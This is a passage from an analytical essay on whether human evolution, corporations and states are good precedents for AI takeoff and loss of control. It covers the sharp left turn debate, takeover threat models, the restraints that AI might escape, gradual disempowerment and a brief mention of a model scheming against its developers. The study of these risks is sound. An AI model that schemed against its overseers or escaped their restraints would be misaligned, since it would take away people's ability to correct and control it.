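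Developers can also overlook useful ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. Ngo suspects that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. Oversights may matter more as computing power grows, because an idea that would have brought a modest gain on a small computer could bring a large gain when it is first tried on a huge computer.

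Ngo also objects that developers may want usefulness but be unable to train for it directly. They might train a system on what is easy to measure and hope that other skills follow, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 to predict text. The skills they care about could then change abruptly, as our ancestors' abilities did.

A defender of Christiano replies in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a comment on Ngo's post, that the argument only needs developers to optimise for something different from what evolution does, not to be better optimisers. This is a fair correction to the 30%, but the problem of measurement remains, because a developer who trains for the wrong thing isn't optimising for usefulness either. Ngo mentions another point in Christiano's favour in a footnote. An animal has to do everything for itself, while people can fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities,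 so the system can be useful long before it can do a whole job.

Christiano gives a good reason to expect AI progress to be smoother than human evolution was, but not a good reason to expect no jumps at all.

### What the gap consists of

The size of the gap depends partly on how people measure it. Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, uses the encephalisation quotient, which adjusts brain size for body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Chimpanzees score five times as high as mice, and humans three times as high as chimpanzees. But in absolute terms, humans are 5 points above chimpanzees, which are only 2 points above mice.

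Tests of ability are more informative. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres and had grown up around people. The children had been talking for about a year but had not learned to read or gone to school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks over several days.

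Some tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or choosing the larger of two quantities. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze. If humans were simply more intelligent in general, the children should have been ahead on both kinds. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct responses:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
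| **Physical tasks overall** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Remembering where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching someone do it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored about twice as high on social ones. Their largest lead was in learning by watching. That test had only three trials but counted for a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead on social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to about 20.

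Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, which let children absorb their group's knowledge and so acquire most other human abilities. They also mention a rival explanation, that humans may be better at understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The children did better on several physical tasks that involved hidden causes, such as working out from a noise where a reward was.

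The experimenters were human, so the apes had to learn from a member of another species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies had found no sign that this matters, and that the children were shyer in the tests than the apes. The children's age is a more serious limit. Adults can do a great deal that no chimpanzee can, and a test of toddlers can't show how much of that ability comes from culture and how much from later brain development.

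Still, a child of two and a half already has a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, and these children did no better than chimpanzees overall on physical tasks. This is evidence against the simplest version of the analogy, in which scaling up a brain three or four times makes it better at everything.

### Culture in other animals

Other animals clearly learn from others to some extent, which matters if such learning is what sets humans apart. According to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, archaeologists have found that chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for more than 4,000 years, and capuchin monkeys for more than 3,000.

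Human culture is also cumulative, meaning that people improve on what they learn and pass on the improvement. Tentative evidence suggests that this happens in other animals too. People wiped out some populations of bighorn sheep and later replaced them with sheep from elsewhere. The new sheep didn't migrate at first, but over decades and generations they migrated further and got better at reaching the fresh grass that appears higher up the mountains in spring.

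Experiments suggest that some animals other than humans can learn from their companions things they could not have worked out alone, which researchers had long doubted. van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, report that chimpanzees learned a skill socially after failing to discover it for themselves. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports a similar ability in an insect with a tiny brain.

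None of these animals has built up knowledge on anything like the human scale. But the results suggest that our ancestors became much better at something other animals already do a little, rather than acquiring a wholly new ability. This makes accurate copying, as in Ngo's calculation, a more plausible explanation for the jump.

### The species in between

Comparing living species makes the gap look wider because every species in between has died out. *Homo erectus*, which appeared about two million years ago and survived until roughly 100,000 years ago, had a brain larger than a chimpanzee's and smaller than ours. If it were still alive, people would probably see a series of steps instead of a single leap. The human lineage also didn't start from modern chimpanzees, which have been evolving separately for as long as we have.

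The extinct species fill the gap in anatomy better than the gap in ability, because we can't test their abilities directly. Herrmann and colleagues suspect that *Homo erectus* still lacked the special human skills of social learning between one and two million years ago. Its brain grew during childhood more like a chimpanzee's, and there is little sign of elaborate cultural differences between its groups.

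The fossils also show that brain size and capability did not rise together. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, as Yudkowsky notes. Our species appeared at least 200,000 years ago, but farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. Most of the increase in what humans can do came long after their brains had stopped growing.

Whether that increase counts as sudden depends on how we measure time. Yudkowsky treats 10,000 years as a very short time in evolution and suggests that the equivalent for AI might be a month. That is roughly right if we measure time as a fraction of the whole history. Ten thousand years is one six-hundredth of the time since our split from chimpanzees, and one six-hundredth of 70 years of AI research is about six weeks. But if we measure it in human lifetimes, 10,000 years leaves plenty of time to notice what is happening. We can't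 determine from fossils which measure applies to AI.

### Pope's explanation of the jump

Soares's "sharp left turn" is the prediction of a fast takeoff in which alignment fails to keep up with the sudden gain in abilities. In the version Pope criticises, evolution slowly built brains, which then improved human abilities far faster than evolution could. Gradient descent might similarly build a process inside a network that improves the network's abilities much faster than gradient descent does.

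Pope gives a different account of why human progress sped up. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die. They pass on only their genes, which selection changes very slowly. Human culture let each generation pass on part of what it had learned, so learning, which is much faster than selection, could suddenly accumulate across generations.

He supports this with an estimate. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, the total is

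$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion}.$$

If only one part in 10,000 of this learning reaches the next generation, it amounts to about 126,000 updates per generation. Selection makes one, so Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than selection.

The multiplication is right, but the conclusion assumes that one brain update is worth as much as a generation of selection. Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more. If a generation of selection were worth a thousand brain updates, the ratio would fall to 126. The figure of one in 10,000 is also a guess.

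The estimate also fits badly with human history as a whole. The six million years since our split from chimpanzees are about 300,000 generations. At Pope's rate, culture would do as much as all the selection over that time in less than three generations, or about 50 years. But humans lived as foragers for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. Most of what parents taught their children must have preserved existing knowledge rather than added to it. Culture can change faster than genes, as it has in the last few centuries, but something else has to explain why it took so long to speed up.

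Pope then argues that AI has no comparable reserve of wasted learning. Developers do train most new models from scratch, but each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. If each uses $g$ times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used about

$$\frac{1}{g} + \frac{1}{g^2} + \cdots = \frac{1}{g-1}$$

times as much as the latest. With $g = 10$, that is 11%. Even if developers could reuse every bit of the earlier training, they would gain very little compared with a factor of 100,000. Some researchers have built systems with an inner and an outer learning process, as evolution did. One well-known method spent 10 to 40 times more computing power on the inner process, and later work got about the same performance with almost none.

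Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AI systems did more and more of the research that improves AI, or if they gathered their own training data. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance, because developers can experiment with weaker versions.

### Can a precedent with a known mechanism still support anything?

Pope concludes from this that there is no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI if we understand what caused the human jump and that cause is absent from AI development. He illustrates the principle with a carmaker called EVO-Inc, whose cars sometimes explode. Investigators discover that insane space clowns run the company and have fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers learn nothing from this about whether their own cars will explode.

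Mowshowitz disagrees even about the EVO-Inc example. If EVO-Inc had dominated the market and made the best cars, he would take its landmines as evidence about whether companies in general avoid obvious dangers. He also reasons about the sudden jump in human progress as he did about genetic fitness. Gradual human progress would have been a reason to expect gradual AI progress, so a sudden jump must be slight evidence against it.

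Pope replies that most facts are not evidence about most other facts, just as the dust on his pillow is not evidence about North Korea's nuclear weapons. He thinks the human jump was almost certain once culture could accumulate, whether or not intelligence has any general tendency to jump. Mowshowitz agrees that if so, people should discuss the mechanisms directly. But he sees the same mechanisms in AI, because AI systems that help train other AI systems resemble people who teach their children.

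Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the other half of the principle, arguing that we don't understand what happened. Animals had many ways to pass things on besides genes, including imitation, parental teaching and the dams that beavers leave to their young. About 10% of the neurons in certain areas of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing. If these neurons help monkeys to imitate, a broad channel for passing on behaviour had already evolved, and it would be strange if so much learning were still being lost.

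Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution, in which ideas spread, vary and compete across many brains. This process then led to the use of fire, symbolic language and trade. To show how abrupt the change could be, he imagines a world where any animal that recites one exact string of 128 bits gains a magical advantage. Animals there might have all the memory and teaching they need, but they would gain no advantage until one of them happened to recite the string.

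A commenter objects that a beaver's dam is not a lesson in building dams, and that copying an action doesn't explain why it works. This is a reasonable defence of Pope, because speech carries far more than imitation does. But it also implies that other animals lose somewhat less of what they learn than his account suggests, as the experiments on chimpanzees and bumblebees also indicate.

Kulveit also points to an inefficiency in AI. If someone explains a new idea to GPT-4, the explanation doesn't carry over to a new conversation. This looks rather like losing what each generation learned. The loss isn't complete, because developers can save conversations and train later models on them, but nobody knows how much developers would gain from a model that kept learning from all its work.

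Pope's principle is correct if we are certain of both its conditions, but we aren't, so the human precedent is still some evidence about AI. Suppose there is an 80% chance that his explanation is right and that its mechanism is absent from AI, and that if he is wrong, there is a 30% chance that whatever did cause the human jump also operates in AI. The relevance weight, the probability that the same regularity governs both cases, is then $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. Someone who gave a jump in AI a 10% probability, and thought that intelligence either always jumps or never does, should raise that probability to about 15%. With the less extreme Beta(1, 9) prior from the earlier table, it would rise only to 10.5%. The precedent therefore provides some evidence of a jump in AI, though it may well be very little.

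The principle also goes too far in banning evolution as an illustration, since an illustration can help someone understand an idea without sharing a mechanism with AI. Whether AI shares a mechanism with evolution can also depend on how the mechanism is described. For example, AI developers don't delete a billion steps of learning after every update, but their progress may still have bottlenecks. One obvious bottleneck is the speed of human researchers, and Pope himself expects faster progress if AI systems remove it.

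In 2013, Yudkowsky considered an objection much like Pope's, that if humans gained most of their advantage by crossing a threshold in communication, AI can't gain the same advantage by crossing it again. He answered that humans may be barely over the threshold, since they still can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another, which AI systems might be able to do. He admitted that going from no sharing to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot. The human case can't settle this, because it shows only the effect of the first step.

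The chimpanzee precedent offers no evidence for the other half of the sharp left turn, the failure of alignment, because chimpanzees did not try to align early humans. Pope expects today's alignment methods to keep working through most improvements in AI, because methods developed for one kind of language model have generally carried over to the next with ordinary engineering work. Mowshowitz expects a large enough gain in ability to break every known method. A defender of Pope answers that more capable models have so far been easier to work with. Another commenter replies that this would stop being true if a model were scheming against its developers.

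### How AI has actually progressed

In the simplest version of the analogy between AI and the human lineage, AI would spend a long time at the level of animals and then pass through the human range almost at once. Alexander describes Yudkowsky's view that the difference in intelligence between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense, while the difference between an average person and Einstein is tiny. An AI system might therefore reach the level of an average person one day and Einstein's the next.

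Chess programs improved gradually. Alexander reports data collected by Katja Grace showing that they took about 50 years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Programs for the board game Go also improved fairly steadily for a long time, but then improved suddenly. As of September 2015, no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

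Alexander suggests that the human range may be wider than Yudkowsky assumed, or that computers are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. The second suggestion fits language models well. An AI system can recall facts better than any person and still fail at something a child can do, so there may be no moment when it is at the level of a chimpanzee or an average person.

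Training has also become more predictable in some respects. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which Pope quotes, the company predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with between 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 of the computing power. This is evidence against sudden changes in what OpenAI measured, but it is weaker evidence about abilities that nobody had thought to measure, which are the ones Ngo worries about.

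In 2021, Yudkowsky described systems like GPT-3 as learning shallow patterns that did not generalise much beyond their training data. He said nobody had yet seen anything between them and humans in generality. By 2026, language models could write large programs and prove new theorems. This progress came through a series of models that people used at every stage, as Christiano's argument would lead us to expect, and did not look like a single step from chimpanzee to human.

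This counts against the simplest version of the analogy but not against every version of Yudkowsky's view. He allowed that systems short of human generality might "hang around for a few years", and he expected the world economy to stay on its usual path until a sudden end. As of late 2026, world output had not doubled within any four-year or one-year period, so Christiano's test did not yet favor either man. The economy's unchanged course was consistent with either a slow takeoff that had barely begun or a fast one that hadn't started.

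The record of steady progress is also weak evidence about what will happen if AI systems take over most AI research, because humans have done the research for nearly all of that period. Progress could still jump at that stage, but the case for a jump depends on how much AI systems would speed up the research, and comparing human and chimpanzee brains doesn't help to estimate that.

### Does the smarter party end up in control?

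Humans decide the future of chimpanzees. Many people explain this by saying that humans are smarter, and conclude that an AI system smarter than us would decide our future. That explanation is based on only one pair of species, however obvious it sounds.

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post whose author claims no expertise in the subject, tests the analogy on other pairs of animals. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards and lions they live alongside, but they don't control these animals, which quite often kill them. The author knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the others or wipes out the less intelligent animals that threaten it.

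These examples refute the claim that greater intelligence always brings control, but it may still do so above some threshold that humans have crossed and chimpanzees haven't. Several people who replied to the post think the threshold was the ability to accumulate knowledge across generations. Others suggest shelter and stored food, or weapons, since a bow lets a weak animal kill a strong one from a distance.

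Intelligence alone did not give humans their present power. One reply quotes the writer David Chapman as saying that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He exaggerates, because people had spread to several continents long before they farmed. But an individual human without a culture is not very capable. Another reply, drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, describes European explorers who died where local people lived comfortably, and isolated societies that lost the ability to make complex things such as boats when their populations became too small.

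Human history also includes conquests in which neither side had a better kind of brain. Spain overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires in the sixteenth century with the help of steel, horses, local allies and disease. An AI system might likewise gain control through numbers, speed or technology without being much more intelligent than a person. The danger therefore depends less on superhuman intelligence, but intelligence alone is also a poor predictor of who will win.

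A further reply on the forum uses game theory to explain why stronger animals often don't destroy their rivals. In the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, two animals compete for something worth $V$. A Hawk fights until it either wins or is injured, losing $C$ if injured, and a Dove gives way to a Hawk. When $C$ is greater than $V$, neither type takes over. The population settles at a proportion $V/C$ of Hawks, which is 20% if $V$ is 2 and $C$ is 10. In a related game, two drivers head straight for each other, and a driver who visibly can't swerve will beat a cleverer one who can.

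Such restraint requires the weaker side to be able to do serious harm. Chimpanzees can't do this to humanity as a whole, so the game doesn't explain our relations with them. It is more relevant to AI systems that are somewhat more capable than people but still depend on them for electricity, computers and repairs. How long that dependence would last is a question about technology, which we can't answer by comparing two animal species.

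If the threshold was the accumulation of knowledge, humans are already above it, and an AI system trained on human writing would be too. The gap between humans and AI would then be unlike the gap between chimpanzees and humans. One forum user argues that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, which leaves AI only an advantage in speed. Others answer that speed could be enough. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI system might copy itself in minutes. They compare being much slower to being awake only one day a month, which would soon make a person lose track of events. There may also be a second threshold above us that we can't see, as chimpanzees couldn't have foreseen writing. The post treats this as an open question and sees no reason to be 90% confident that one exists.

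Chimpanzees had no part in making humans, whereas people build AI systems and can choose what they learn, test them before giving them tools, and keep the power to switch them off. Human dominance over chimpanzees is a reason to take loss of control seriously, but it is not evidence about how well those precautions work.

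## Corporations as a precedent for superhuman agents

People set up corporations, regulate them, fine them and sometimes close them down, whereas chimpanzees never had any control over humans. Corporations are therefore the only one of the three precedents with a record of how well people restrain agents that can do more than any individual. Writers have drawn opposite conclusions from that record.

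Chiang thinks the record is bad. He writes that the people in charge of a company are presumably capable of asking whether its plans are wise, but that capitalism doesn't reward them for asking. He also thinks technology billionaires such as Bill Gates and Elon Musk fear AI because they assume a superintelligent system would share their own attitude in business and stop at nothing. He accepts that the fear is sincere but doesn't think it reflects a real threat.

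Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a resemblance between companies and AI can't show that AI is safe. He argued that fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, but it would be absurd to conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that nobody will ever build a fusion plant. Some of his readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism, not AI. Most of the essay is about capitalism, but Chiang's explanation of why people fear AI is a claim about AI, and Alexander is right that the origin of a fear doesn't settle whether it is justified.

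Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, uses companies to forecast what AI will do. Stross argues that whatever a company's stated purpose, it needs revenue, or it goes bust or a rival takes it over. Companies therefore lobby, and sometimes bribe, to keep money coming in. He describes the roughly 1.25 million people who die on the roads each year as a side effect of an "ecosystem" of carmakers, oil companies and road builders. He concludes that society's controls work poorly against companies that corrupt their regulators, and will work even worse against software that changes faster than the law can.

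### Grace's argument step by step

The reassuring argument that Katja Grace made for AI Impacts, by putting "corporation" in place of "AI" in the standard case for catastrophe, has five premises:

1. Corporations are agents that pursue goals.
2. Their goals don't fully match human ones, and nobody has a reliable way to make them match.
3. Corporations are far more capable than any individual.
4. If agents with these features generally take control of the future, corporations will do so.
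5. Corporations will not do so.

It follows that such agents don't generally take control, but the counterexample works only if corporations have the features in question. Grace thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

### Is a company an agent?

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" is more than shorthand for what the company's managers intend. He defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. Economists explain what companies do by attributing beliefs and goals to them, and List argues that we have provisional grounds for thinking a property is real if an explanation can't do without it. He adds that a profit-maximising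 company may fit the economists' model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does.

List also cites mathematical results showing that a group's view on a question need not match what most of its members think about that question. Suppose three directors have agreed to build a factory only if demand is strong and the site is safe:

| | Is demand strong? | Is the site safe? | Should we build? |
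|---|---|---|---|
| First director | yes | yes | yes |
| Second director | yes | no | no |
| Third director | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the board votes on each of the two reasons and follows the rule, the company builds the factory, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. If the board votes directly on whether to build, the company doesn't build it. Anyone predicting what the company will do must therefore know its procedures as well as its directors' opinions.

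Not every group that acts together is an agent. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They share a goal and achieve it, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company has procedures for deciding how to pursue its goals in many situations, and they keep working when its staff change.

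Grace's first premise therefore holds. But Pettit adds that human groups, unlike ant colonies, work only because their members knowingly go along with what the group requires. They may do so unwillingly, like workers whose alternative is starvation. List makes the related point that people make up a company but only cause an AI system to exist. Once the system is running, it may need little or nothing from them.

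### Does it have one goal?

Raising the value of a company's shares is not the same as benefiting its shareholders, which is usually given as the company's purpose. A shareholder may live downstream of the company's factory and drink the water it pollutes. Many investors also own shares in competing companies. If one company gains $10 million by destroying a rival worth $30 million, an investor who owns 1% of each loses $200,000, even though the first company has done what people expect of it.

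This supports Grace's second premise, since a company's goals can conflict even with the interests of its owners. But companies don't single-mindedly maximise share value. Stross says they have several agendas at once, including their stated purpose, profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds that an executive may pass up a profitable plan for fear of going to prison.

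Those who fear AI could reply that companies are safe because they pursue their goals inconsistently, and that an advanced AI system would be much more consistent. This might be true, but it needs evidence. Grace points out that perfect maximisation takes more computation than any physical system can perform, so every real agent falls short of it. She describes a possible future in which an AI system tries to make Walmart profitable much as a good manager would, by forecasting sales and planning strategy, without considering whether to take over the world.

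### Three ways to be superhuman

Whether companies are superhuman depends on what "superhuman" means. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at work they can divide among themselves. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, even if it is no faster.

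Companies come closest to the collective form. Arbital's example is that the best airliner Boeing can design is far better than the best that any one of its engineers could design alone. Suppose the design takes 10,000 person-years of work, of which 3 years consist of steps that have to happen one after another. One engineer would need 10,000 years. If the rest of the work divides perfectly among 5,000 engineers, they need

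$$3 + \frac{9{,}997}{5{,}000} \approx 5 \text{ years}.$$

The project would take 50,000 engineers 3.2 years, and no number of engineers could finish it in less than 3. A large workforce can do a great deal of work, but it can't speed up a chain of thought in which each step depends on the last. As AISafety.info puts it, no company could program an operating system in one minute, however many people it hired.

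People can't easily divide the task of choosing a move in Go. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010. The company could let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would not play much better than that player and would lose to the world champion. Similarly, in 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game played over the internet against a large team that voted on its moves.

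A company can also ask everyone for an idea and pick the best. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of 10 ideas then scores about 131 on average, the best of 100 about 150, the best of 1,000 about 165 and the best of 10,000 about 177. Each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. These figures are generous, because they are right only if people think independently and the boss can tell which idea is best.

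In its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that a professional commentator first took for a mistake but that helped it win the game. If an employee of the imaginary company had suggested that move, a manager would probably have rejected it. AISafety.info makes a similar point about physics, arguing that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have discovered general relativity, whereas Einstein did.

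So Grace's third premise is true of collective ability, but not of speed or quality. Arbital goes further and argues that companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee. They also show little interest in improving how they think. Few, for example, have set up internal prediction markets, where staff bet on things like whether a project will finish on time, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers.

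The AI systems that people fear most would be superhuman in all three ways, so humanity's survival alongside companies can't show that such systems are safe. It is still evidence against the claim that outperforming individuals at a wide range of valuable work is enough to take over the world.

### What holds companies back

Companies face at least five restraints, and their good record, such as it is, may depend on any of them.

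A corporation's staff can refuse orders or reveal secrets. According to Arbital, even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to a plan that killed them too. In 1996 Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, said on American television that the company had manipulated its cigarettes to strengthen the effect of nicotine. But cigarettes had killed millions of people by then, so this restraint works much better against a plan that would kill the staff than against one that slowly harms strangers.

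The law can punish managers personally. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the shareholders might gain, but the person who arranged it would risk prison. Competition also restrains companies, since each must deal with rivals, suppliers and governments run by people who think as fast as its own staff. According to Stross, a typical company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms lasted about 60 years in the 1950s, but now lasts less than 20.

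Companies also grow slowly, because they can't copy an experienced engineer and must hire or train another. Finally, a company needs living customers, so it would have nobody to sell to if it killed everyone.

The East India Company shows what can happen when some of these restraints are weak. It was a British trading company with its own army, operating months by sea from the government that had chartered it, and it came to rule much of India. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and many of them mutinied in 1857. Britain suppressed the rebellion and took over the company's territories the following year. A company can therefore seize a country, which makes the last of Grace's premises less secure than it looks. But the company depended on its soldiers' obedience, and a stronger government eventually removed it from power, and neither restraint would necessarily apply to AI.

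An AI system acting on its own would have no human staff to object. Someone with enough computers could copy it quickly, and prison would not deter it. It would face competition from other AI systems, but Arbital warns that a small lead could grow large if the leading system thought much faster than its rivals' developers. It might need people to supply electricity and repairs only temporarily.

These critical disanalogies point to the further premise needed to answer Grace's argument, that AI systems, unlike companies, don't consist of people who can restrain them. Her argument shows that the basic case is incomplete without such a premise, but it doesn't show that the premise is false. List's distinction between constituting an agent and causing one is a good reason to think it is true.

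### Companies run largely by AI

Companies could lose most of these restraints without any AI system rebelling. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a product. These institutions also need people to do their work, so they have an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more but is easy to overlook, because nobody has seen an economy that didn't need people.

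In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Most people have money to spend because they can do useful work. If AI systems did that work more cheaply, wages would fall, and companies would have less reason to care what people want. If households' share of spending fell from 70% to 20%, a boycott by every household would leave 80% of spending untouched.

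An AI workforce would also weaken the restraint that staff provide. Kulveit and colleagues expect that unions would lose their bargaining power and that harmful industries would find it easy to recruit. One reply is that developers can train AI systems to refuse illegal or cruel orders. But suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing a crime. The probability that at least one of them does so is

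$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 99.996\%.$$

If a corporation committing a crime employs 1,000 copies of a single AI system instead of human workers, and there is a 1% chance that this system is disposed to expose the crime, the copies will probably all stay silent. Training could raise the 1% to 99%, which would make the AI workforce an excellent safeguard. Protection then depends heavily on one company's training decisions, whereas a human workforce provides some protection without anyone planning it.

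Competition would continue, but it might start to work against people. A company that insisted on human approval for every important decision would be slower than one that didn't, and might lose customers or investors. Companies and workers would also invest less in skills they expected AI to replace, which would make people even less competitive.

| Restraint | Company of people | Company run largely by AI | AI system acting alone |
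|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who refuse or leak | many independent people | few people, and AI staff who may all act alike | none |
| Law | can punish managers | can punish the remaining managers and owners | might restrict or shut it down |
| Competition | limits each company | may penalise human control | depends on how far ahead it is |
| Slow copying | yes | much weaker | much weaker |
| Need for living customers | strong | weaker as wages fall | possibly none |

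Governments could respond by taxing AI profits and giving the money to citizens, who might then live well, at least for a time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make citizens dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on their work or taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence policy, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Several steps in this forecast could fail. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume AI will progress without interruption. People might also prefer human doctors or teachers, or pass laws to keep humans in charge of important decisions. But even an uncertain forecast weakens the use of companies as reassurance about AI. Companies' record comes from a time when they needed people, so it is poor evidence about a time when they might not.

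### Would governments be a better comparison?

The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, so a study of how the most powerful human organisations behave should include states as well as companies. List and Pettit count states as group agents too.

States have a much worse record than companies. They have fought world wars, committed genocide and built enough nuclear weapons to kill a large part of humanity. Companies have done nothing on this scale, but governments would not let them own nuclear weapons, and the East India Company's history suggests that some might have used an army if they had one. Companies may have a milder record partly because states, which are stronger agents, constrain them.

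States also support part of Grace's conclusion. No government has ever ruled the whole world, and none has lasted forever. But again, the record is weak evidence about small risks of a very large disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union, and then Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of a nuclear war between them had been 1% every year, the probability of avoiding one for 77 years would have been $0.99^{77}$, or about 46%. An observation selection effect weakens the evidence further, since a sufficiently terrible war would have left few people to study it.

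Some of the near misses show how much depended on individuals. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about repression. Even a totalitarian state needs people to serve in its police and army, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd or join a coup. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove that obstacle.

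States differ in how much they need their citizens, so comparing them roughly tests the claim that dependence keeps institutions responsive. Rentier states get most of their revenue from sources such as oil rather than from taxing citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such governments are less accountable because they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without asking the public for money. By contrast, states that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

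The test is imperfect because countries with oil differ from others in many ways. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before the oil money arrived. Its example offers some hope that institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them if people establish them early enough. But even Norway still relies on human officials, soldiers and workers.

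Adding states to the comparison therefore makes the precedent less reassuring but more informative. The broader comparison shows that powerful agents can do enormous harm without taking over the world, and it gives some support to the idea that needing people limits what such agents can do.

### What the record can teach about oversight

Regulation can make a powerful industry much safer. Stross recalls that indicators and brakes on all four wheels were optional on cars in the 1930s, seat belts weren't standard in the 1950s, and cars in the 1970s had no crumple zones. Laws changed this, although the companies still had the same basic interest in selling cars. People can therefore restrain an agent to a useful extent without first giving it the right goals.

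Stross also describes two common ways regulation fails. The first is regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the industry it oversees. Regulators of a complicated technology need expertise, and most of the experts have worked for the companies. AI regulators face the same difficulty, and may also come to rely on AI systems to explain what other AI systems are doing. The second is regulatory lag. In 2011, the European Union began requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies, small files that help track them, but by then websites already had other ways to track people.

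When an organisation causes harm, it can also happen that no one is held fully responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but List notes that the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. He thinks the company itself should have been liable. He also thinks regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes work only if the systems can reason morally or a person or company has agreed to be liable for them. The second condition is easier to enforce, because a fine gives a company a reason to be careful but may not give an AI system one.

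All these methods assume that the overseers can understand what they are overseeing. An inspector may know less about aircraft than Boeing does, but can hire engineers as good as Boeing's to check the design. Arbital notes that companies consist of humans, so they don't generally come up with strategies that humans can't foresee, unless their researchers know something secret. A regulator can learn such secrets by demanding the documents.

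Documents would help much less with a system that surpassed every person in quality of thought. People could still judge some of its work by results, as they can see who has won a game of Go without understanding the winning move. Judging by results isn't safe when a plan's harm would appear only after it was too late to stop. Regulators have never had to judge a company's plan that no person could understand, because people inside the company have had to understand its plans well enough to approve them and carry them out.

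## When experiments on AI systems outweigh the analogies

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that the precedent of human evolution is out of date, because researchers can now train an AI system, put it in an unfamiliar situation and see what it does. In 2005, the precedent may have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI. The paper compares this to estimating the casualties of a war. Before a war starts, the record of past wars is a reasonable guide. Most have had fewer than a million casualties, so the next one probably will too. But it would be absurd to estimate the casualties of the Russo-Ukrainian war this way, because even poor evidence from the war itself is far more informative.

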